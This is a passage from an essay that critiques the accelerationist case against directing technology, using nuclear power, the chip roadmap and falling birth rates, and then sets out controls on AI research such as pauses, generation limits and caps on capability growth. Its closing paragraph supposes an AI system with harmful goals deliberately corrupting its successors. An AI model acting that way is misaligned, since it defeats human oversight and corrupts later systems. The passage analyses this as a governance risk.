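Germany is a clearer case, because its government decided to close its reactors and the last three shut in April 2023. This shows that people can stop a working technology, at least within one country. But other countries kept building reactors, and Germany got its electricity from other sources. Nuclear power is therefore consistent with a weaker version of exclusion, in which people can choose between technologies but can't halt growth as a whole. Even then, the choice affects costs, pollution and safety, so human direction can matter even if total output hardly changes.

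### "Conscious and deliberate propulsion"

Andreessen describes a process that depends on people. He defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and says its purpose is to ensure that the law of accelerating returns comes true. If people have to ensure that a law comes true, it is a goal rather than a law of nature. He also writes that people have always been the masters of technology and quotes the physicist David Deutsch's statement that the future is "open, not predetermined".

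Human choices also have large effects in his examples. He says that slowing AI would cost lives, that bad ideas stopped nuclear power, and that Americans could build the plants "anytime we decide we want to". He also says that Nixon was right about the 1,000 plants, although a national target for a single technology looks much like the central planning he condemns elsewhere.

The *Notes* have a similar tension. They urge readers to help the process accelerate and warn that over-regulation slows it, but they also speak of following the "will of the universe". A tendency in nature doesn't establish what people should do. A reader commenting on the *Notes* imagines a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because the universe favours recycling her nutrients.

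In a more coherent version of the e/acc position, the loop needs millions of people to invent, invest and buy, but nobody should decide for all of them. Deliberate effort is welcome as long as it comes from many competing sources. This removes most of the contradiction, but the praise for Nixon's target still conflicts with it.

### Many choosers and no director

The *Notes* support this position with the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, under which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. For companies, the growth rate takes the place of fitness. If half the economy consists of companies that grow by 10% a year and half of companies that don't grow, average growth is 5%. The faster companies gradually become a larger part of the economy, so average growth rises, at first by about 0.25 percentage points a year. If every company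 grew by 5%, average growth would stay at 5%.

This is a good argument for letting companies try different things. But the effect fades as the fast companies take over, and average growth can't exceed 10% unless someone creates a company that grows faster than that. Selection acts on variety but doesn't explain where the variety comes from. In the chip industry, some of it came from military contracts and public laboratories. The theorem also measures only growth, so a company that grows by pushing its costs onto other people counts as a success.

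The argument about knowledge is strongest against detailed plans. In 1987 the SEMATECH planners listed X-rays among the options for printing 350-nanometre features, but in 1994 the industry decided to keep using an existing type of ultraviolet light. Forcing everyone to switch to X-rays could have wasted years. Other kinds of direction require much less knowledge. A government can guarantee a price for solar electricity without knowing which panel design will win, and it can ban a dangerous product without a model of the whole economy.

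The roadmap is the best counterexample to the claim that control works by suppressing variety and therefore slows progress. It reduced variety by getting competitors to aim for the same features at the same time, yet progress probably sped up. Companies still competed over how to meet the targets. The *Notes* partly allow for this, since they describe hierarchies of control as part of a civilisation's intelligence and require only that these hierarchies adapt. Their argument therefore opposes only rigid direction, which makes it much weaker than an argument against all direction.

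### When free choices break the loop

The loop can also stop when people are free to choose. Kremer's loop of people and ideas broke as hundreds of millions of parents chose to have fewer children. No world authority ordered the change, although some governments promoted birth control and China spent decades punishing parents who had more children than it allowed.

Most parents who had fewer children were responding to their own circumstances, such as higher incomes, better education for women and the cost of raising children. Andreessen instead lists depopulation among the movement's enemies and calls it a "nihilistic wish" of elites. Yet the e/acc argument recommends decentralised decisions like these parents' choices, made by the people with the most information about them. Those choices hurt the loop's growth, even though they were good for many families.

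This case counts against both sides, because some choices can change the course of the whole economy but are hard for any government to reverse. Accelerationists can't assume that free choices will always add up to faster growth, and people who favour direction have to explain why governments that want more births have usually achieved only small increases.

### What people still control in AI research

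The points where people can control AI research are more obvious than those in family life, because a few companies do most of the leading work. Managers decide how to divide computing power, when to start a large training run and whether to release a model. Governments can restrict chips, and local authorities can refuse permission for data centres. These controls apply to different parts of the loop, and some leave far less time to act than others. The times in the table are Ord's rough estimates, and the last column gives examples of possible controls.

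| Part of the loop | Time for one turn | Examples of control |
|---|---|---|
| New machines for printing chips | Possibly decades | Export rules, decisions by suppliers |
| A new pretraining method | Months | Computing budgets, approval of training runs |
| Changes to the software that gives an AI agent its tools | Seconds | Limits on changes without human review |

People can easily intervene in a process that takes months. If each change takes seconds, they have to set limits in advance and rely on automatic checks. Faster loops therefore leave less room for human judgement even when people keep the formal power to stop them.

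Ord lists several restrictions that a law, an industry standard or a company policy could impose, including careful monitoring, a cap on monthly increases in AI capabilities, pauses when systems reach certain levels, and bans on some methods of self-improvement. A minimum generation time prevents a singularity, so a required wait between generations might seem enough to control the pace.

A minimum time between generations would not be enough without a limit on the size of each improvement. In the earlier example with six-month generations, capability still rises from 1 to 1,806 in two years. If a rule also prevented capability from more than doubling in each generation, it would reach no more than 16. To enforce such a rule, regulators would need an agreed measure of capability. They would also have to cover small software updates as well as major new models, or a company could keep improving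 its systems between official generations.

It is also harder to coordinate a slowdown than it was to coordinate the chip roadmap. A chip company that ignored the roadmap risked having no suitable equipment and losing sales, whereas an AI company that ignored a required pause could gain an advantage over those that obeyed it. Kurzweil's "economic suicide" is therefore a serious objection to one company or country waiting alone, but a weaker one to a rule that covers all the main competitors and lets each check that the others are complying.

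People have directed research throughout the growth record, so it contains no example of people keeping control after machines took over the research. Ord gives three reasons why control might become harder. Automated research could speed up the creation of dangers more than work on reducing them. Larger jumps between releases could leave society no chance to learn from the problems of moderately powerful systems. A single AI system with harmful goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors. A slower pace would directly help with the first two problems, but it would help with the third only if people used the extra time to find the corruption before the next system inherited it.
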